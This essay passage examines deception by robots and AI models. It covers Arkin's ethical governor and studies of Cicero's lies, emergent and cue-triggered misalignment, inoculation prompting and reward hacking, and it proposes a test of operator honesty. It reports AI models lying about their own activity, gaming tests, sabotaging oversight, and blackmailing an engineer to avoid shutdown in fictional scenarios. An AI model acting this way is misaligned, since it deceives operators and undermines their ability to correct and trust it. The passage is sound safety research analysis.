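Arkin and colleagues tested a prototype of the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral inside a permitted zone, and its control software proposes to attack. The governor blocks the attack because it classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and reports this reason to the human commander. This assumes that the robot can identify targets accurately, which Arkin and colleagues admitted was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

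The governor would not stop the carrier from committing perfidy. It doesn't screen the carrier's transmission of a medical code, because the carrier isn't firing a weapon. It may also allow the carrier to shoot at the patrol afterwards, because the soldiers are lawful targets. Each action passes when judged separately, and none of the evidence that Arkin and colleagues describe records what the robot has led its target to believe. The network defence agent that poses as the Red Cross has no weapons, so the governor would not screen any of its actions.

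To screen deceptive signals, the governor would have to check every transmission, marking and disguise before the robot used it. Arkin and colleagues express the rule about landmarks as a short logical condition, and a rule against using known medical codes could have the same form. Signals that merely resemble protected ones are harder to screen, as they are for the route planners, because the governor would have to predict what the mark will believe. Wagner and Arkin's algorithm already predicts where the mark will think the robot is. Designers would have to extend it to predict whether the mark will think the law protects the robot.

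The governor would also need a memory, so that it could block a shot at someone who was holding back because of an earlier signal. It already forbids lethal force unless the rules of engagement require it, and designers could add a similar default that blocks any false signal the operator has not authorised.

Reports to the operator need a different check that compares them with what the robot did. The governor could make this comparison only if it had a record that the reporting software could not alter. Even then, it would have to detect omissions as well as false statements.

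Arkin and colleagues also describe an ethical adaptor, which raises a number they call guilt when a robot causes more harm than expected, and restricts the robot's weapons as that number rises. In one simulated mission, a strike unexpectedly kills two civilians and damages a building, which raises guilt by 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 50 + 25) = 57.75 on a scale that ends at 100. The robot then loses the use of its most powerful bombs. After a second such strike, it loses the use of all its weapons until a human reviews the mission or overrides the block.

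A similar mechanism could revoke a carrier's permission to deceive after its operator found a false report. It would be useful mainly against careless or clumsy deception, because the operator has to discover the false report.

### The debate about deceptive robots

In *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin raises ethical concerns about his own research. He explains that he and his colleagues intended the work for military use, where people widely accept deception, but asks how anyone can ensure it stays there. He contrasts Kant's view that lying is fundamentally wrong with the utilitarian view that some deceptions do good, such as one that calms a panicking person during a rescue. He does not choose between them. He wants to start a discussion, and he points out that researchers have no guidelines on the subject.

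He repeated much of this in *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), six years after the squirrel and bird studies began to appear. He wrote that there were still no guidelines, although an initiative of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, was considering the question. He warned that people might eventually be unable to trust their own intelligent devices.

*Time* included the work on the hide-and-seek experiments in its list of the 50 best inventions of 2010, while a *New York Magazine* writer called it "a stunning display of hubris" and a writer for Wired Science suggested that the researchers had made "a terrible, terrible mistake". The criticism seems excessive, given that the experiments used two small robots and produced the wrong signal in a third of the trials. But the critics were right that the method is not limited to such simple robots. It needs only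 a list of possible signals and a model of the mark, and a more capable machine could have much better versions of both.

Arkin worries most that these techniques will spread beyond the military. Confining them to military use would protect civilians from deceptive robots, but not the soldiers who have to rely on those robots' reports.

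## Experiments on deception and honesty in trained AI models

The two-observer planner by Kulkarni and colleagues separates enemy from ally with a minus sign that an engineer can read and check, but a trained model has no equivalent. A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. Developers then adjust it by showing it example answers (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning. Both methods change numbers that the model uses for every task, so training on one task can alter its behavior on another.

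If engineers reward a carrier's model whenever an enemy patrol goes the wrong way, the model could learn to mislead only the enemy, or to tell anyone whatever gets the mission finished. Both dispositions earn the same score as long as no training mission includes a friendly brigade whose questions could get in the way of the mission. Because nobody has written a rule for whom to deceive, the engineers have to test which disposition the model has learned.

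Training can teach an AI model to deceive opponents. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned to play the computer war game StarCraft II. It learned to send troops towards places it was not going to attack, much like the carrier's feint to the south. AlphaStar only had to win, though, and never had to report to anyone.

### Cicero

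Meta's Cicero negotiated with people in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players talk in private and then all move at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people in 2022 and scored more than twice their average. They write that it did so while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

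The method tied messages to plans:

1. A planning module predicted the other players' moves and chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to. This pair of plans was the *intent*.
2. A language model wrote a message to fit the intent. It had learned from human games in which another model labelled each message with the moves it implied. The researchers trained the labelling model only on situations where an automatic lie detector found no lie.
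3. Filters discarded messages that contradicted the intent, and messages that would give away a plan to Cicero's cost.

Experts judged that 93% of the messages fitted the plan before filtering, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the plan nor the state of the board. In a small test, the filter for contradictions caught 65% of the contradictions.

Cicero based each message on its plan at the time, but nothing kept its later plans consistent with what it had said. It recalculated its intent whenever it sent or received a message, so it could promise peace, find a better move and attack. The planner supplied moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the intent came from a model that imitated human players, who often lie in Diplomacy.

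Park and colleagues found several deceptions in the game records. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. Cicero misled one player and kept another informed, which is roughly what a brigade wants from its carrier. But Germany was only a temporary partner, and in other cases Cicero broke agreements with its allies.

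Another lie is more relevant to operators. After Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The intents described moves on the board, so they did not cover this message. It was a false account of the machine's own activity, like option (f), and probably came from imitating what people write in such chats.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found that Cicero was less deceptive than its opponents. The researchers ran 24 new games with people who knew that a bot was playing, and used a program to compare promised moves with actual ones. Cicero broke a commitment to a human in 0.76% of its messages, while humans did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of those to each other. The players still marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the share for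 messages from humans.

These findings are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, who picked out striking examples rather than estimating a rate. In an accuracy check, only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real. The program also couldn't detect false promises of alliance or deceptions built up over a long conversation, and the North Sea plot was partly of this kind. Cicero may well have lied less often than people do, but it still lied despite a serious effort to make it honest.

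### How bad conduct spreads

Cicero's developers tried to train it to be honest. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to behave badly in one narrow area, then checked whether the models' behavior changed in other areas.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The rate of such answers on unrelated tasks rose from 0 to about 20%, according to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026).

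Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training on wrong advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. They also got it by training another model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer. Inside GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity that resembled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This suggests that the training changes which character the model plays.

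The researchers found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. They also tested models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, a behavior known as reward hacking. These models showed no broad malice, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Those changes matter most to an operator, and a test for malice alone would have missed them.

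Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured the effect on honesty directly. In one test, MASK, they asked a model a question neutrally and then again in a situation that pressured it to lie, such as having to sell an unsafe product. In another, DeceptionBench, they compared the model's reasoning with its final answer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) applies MASK to a larger model.

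| Bad training data | Model | Measure | Comparison | After bad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | Honesty, MASK (disinformation) | 71.2 after sound code | 36.8 |
| Wrong mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | Honesty, MASK (providing facts) | 56.9 after correct mathematics | 34.3 |
| Wrong medical advice | Llama 3.1 8B | Honesty, MASK (providing facts) | 55.1 after correct advice | 38.0 |
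| Wrong medical advice | Llama 3.1 8B | Deception, DeceptionBench | 22.2% after correct advice | 34.5% |
| Risky financial advice | Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty, MASK | 56.3% before training | 46.2% |

Training on wrong mathematics did not lower honesty in the disinformation test, and part of the DeceptionBench gap arises because training on correct medical advice reduced deception from 26.9%. But when wrong medical answers made up only 1% of otherwise ordinary training data, honesty fell by 25% in Qwen2.5 7B and by 8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

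The model trained to write insecure code was learning to harm the user who had asked for its help. A feint serves the person who orders it, so this result does not show that a model trained to deceive the enemy will also lie to its own brigade.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to training a model to deceive. Its base model deceived in 51% of cases when it had an incentive to, and rewarding deception did not clearly raise that figure. But after fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 77% in the honest control condition, whether the training favoured deception or honesty. The training was small in scale. If the pattern holds more widely, an operator would face a model that lies about as often but is harder to catch.

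### Saying that the conduct was requested

Betley and colleagues had already trained a model on the same answers, but with the user asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a method. They train the model on data that includes an instruction asking for the bad conduct, then remove the instruction when they test the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added. When they removed the instruction, the model used capitals but still answered in English.

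Tan and colleagues then trained models on three kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the emergent misalignment in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow behavior in the data. For insecure code, it also worked to tell the model that its code often had subtle errors but that it was honest outside code. A similar instruction that didn't mention the errors did not work. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model as a whole.

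For a carrier, the instruction could be true. Its engineers could state in every training mission that the brigade has ordered it to deceive the enemy and expects a full report.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the benefit in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became misaligned in other settings, but those that were told cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that never cheated. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit, so the benefit may depend on the model or the set-up.

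A more serious problem is that the misalignment may only be hidden. Dubiński and colleagues tested models that seemed well behaved, then added cues that resembled the training data, such as a request to format the answer as a piece of code:

| Training | Model | Bad answers, ordinary questions | Bad answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
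| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |

One of their experiments has nearly the same form as the carrier's task. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers under an instruction to answer trivia questions in an obviously wrong way and handle everything else "truthfully and helpfully". They then asked it questions unrelated to trivia. When they repeated the instruction word for word, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Under two differently worded instructions, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment.

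So limiting the permission to lie to one subject did not prevent other misconduct while that permission was in force. A carrier's honesty matters most while the deception order applies, because the brigade needs its reports then. A report about a feint necessarily mentions the enemy, the false route and the broadcast, all of which would have appeared in training.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a related method that marks bad training data with an invented word. The misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt. It rose to 0.43 when the prompt mentioned a simulation and 0.51 when it mentioned a quarantine, although neither of those two prompts contained the invented word.

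### Lying without training to lie

Many models deceive opponents without special training when a game makes deception useful. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a hidden faction. Each model received an invented record of the earlier rounds, learned that it was the secret leader, and then had to answer other players who demanded to know its side. A rule forbade lying, but nobody enforced it. All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often any of them would lie.

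*Four Bridges* (2026) measured how often models deceive in a game where some players have information that others lack and nobody tells the players to deceive. Every model deceived at least sometimes. The average rate was 73%, with a range from 6% to 100%. The range is more informative than the average because it shows that models differ greatly even when all of them could gain by deceiving.

In the sustainability game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), models announced their next move before acting. Their actions did not match their announcements in 44% of cases when the rules gave no permission to lie, and in 65% when the rules explicitly allowed it. Some mismatches could be changes of mind, as with Cicero's promises. Direct betrayal stayed rare, at no more than about 2% of announcements. If explicit permission increases lying this much, the wording of a carrier's deception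 order could affect how much the carrier deceives, and perhaps whom.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) found that rewarding models only for victory did not reliably teach them to play hidden-role games well. Training worked better when it also rewarded them for reading and influencing other players. A military developer who wanted a capable deceiver might use the same method, but the system's skill at influencing people would be just as useful against its own operator as against an enemy.

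Models also deceive outside games. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model had deceived outsiders without being asked to.

Attempts to suppress deception by changing a model's internal activity have had mixed results. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 internal features that an automatic labelling tool had linked to deception, but the model still lied. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* had more success steering models towards honesty. In the Llama model trained on risky financial advice, this raised the honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4%, although 24.2% of its answers to other questions were still misaligned. Such an intervention would also have to leave the carrier able to deceive the enemy, which neither experiment tested.

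### Honest reports about the model's own work

An operator mostly needs to know what the machine did. *DecepEval* (2026) tests whether a model reports this honestly in ordinary office and software tasks. For example, a tool reports that a requested file does not exist, and the model can then admit the failure or claim that it downloaded the file. No enemy is involved, and the model's only reason to lie is that it is supposed to finish the task.

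If a carrier's score falls each time it reports a detour, it has another reason to leave things out of its reports. Its designers should therefore keep its reports from affecting the score, or at least penalise a detour equally whether or not the carrier reports it.

In an Anthropic study of which kinds of training improve a model's conduct in new situations, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. According to Anthropic's summary, as quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of cases, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

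Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on example answers alone reduced blackmail only from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to the same answers reduced it to 3%. Training a model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas was also effective, and 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of such advice had as much effect as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

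This suggests that explaining why the brigade needs the truth may teach a carrier more than a thousand example reports would. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this idea. It describes training models on documents that discuss a written specification of how a model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

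A specification of this sort can require honesty towards operators. The one in *SIGMA* (2026) requires a model to be transparent with its "principal hierarchy", the people it answers to, even if telling the truth leads to its shutdown. A military version would also need rules on whom the model may deceive.

Jose and Stastny's experiment shows how this could fail. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, and the model endorsed this view when asked directly, in debates, and despite attempts to argue it out of this position. When it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. They suggest that such documents can create a new association but do not easily replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Deceiving an enemy may be an easier case, because human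 writing includes many loyal soldiers who did so, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### From chat models to weapons

Nearly all of this evidence comes from chat models that answer questions or play games in text. A model that tells a bored user to do something dangerous counts as misaligned in these studies, but that doesn't show that an autonomous vehicle would fire a weapon or hide a patrol.

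The explanation may not carry over to every military system either. If emergent misalignment works by changing which character a model plays, it depends on the model having learned many characters from human writing. A route planner trained from scratch on simulated missions has learned none. It could still learn to misreport its route if doing so raised its score, but specifications and inoculation prompts would not help because the planner does not process text.

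The experiments apply most directly to a carrier that uses a language model to choose its deceptions, write its reports or both. Some of the risk might disappear if one component planned the deceptions and another, never trained on them, wrote reports from an unaltered log. Cicero suggests that such a design may fail where its components connect, since its language model could still produce messages that its planner had not chosen.

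### The missing test

No published experiment seems to train a model to deceive an adversary and then check whether it reports truthfully to its operator. The closest designs involve agents that negotiate for somebody. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests agents that deal with a counterparty on behalf of a principal, for example in the sale of a used car. It checks whether the agent leaks the principal's secrets, gives way under pressure or refuses the principal's reasonable requests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect a principal's information. An agent could do well on both and still falsely tell its principal that it had bargained hard.

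Experimenters could extend this design with a report. The agent would complete a mission against an adversary it may lawfully mislead, then report to an operator who had not seen what happened. With a full record of the mission, they could measure:

- how often the adversary acts on the false belief, since a model that deceives nobody would pass the rest of the test too easily;
- how often the report contains a false statement that the agent's own information contradicts, which is how *Trilemma* (2026) defines a false claim and which leaves out honest sensor errors;
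- how many of the deceptions the report omits;
- what a person believes about the mission after reading only the report, which would catch a misleading selection of true facts;
- how often the agent uses a forbidden deception, such as a medical code.

The second, third and fourth measurements correspond to the three demands of operator honesty.

The test also needs comparisons. Suppose 2% of a model's reports are false before training and 9% are false after it learns to deceive the enemy. If a copy trained on the same missions with only camouflage and back roads reached 8%, pressure to complete missions would explain most of the rise, and banning deception would hardly help. Another copy, trained to deceive with an instruction that describes the deception as ordered, would show whether inoculation reduces false reports.

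Some missions should give the agent a reason to lie, such as an operator who will call it back if the road sounds dangerous. Others should include a friendly battalion that is not entitled to the truth, and an enemy who poses as the operator. The experimenters should ask for reports during a deception and long after it. They should also vary whether the wording of these requests resembles the training missions, because cues made so much difference in the chat models.

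Testers would need many missions to show that a model rarely files false reports. If it files none in 300 independent missions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a brigade running 100 such missions a month could expect about one false report a month, and would not know which report was false.
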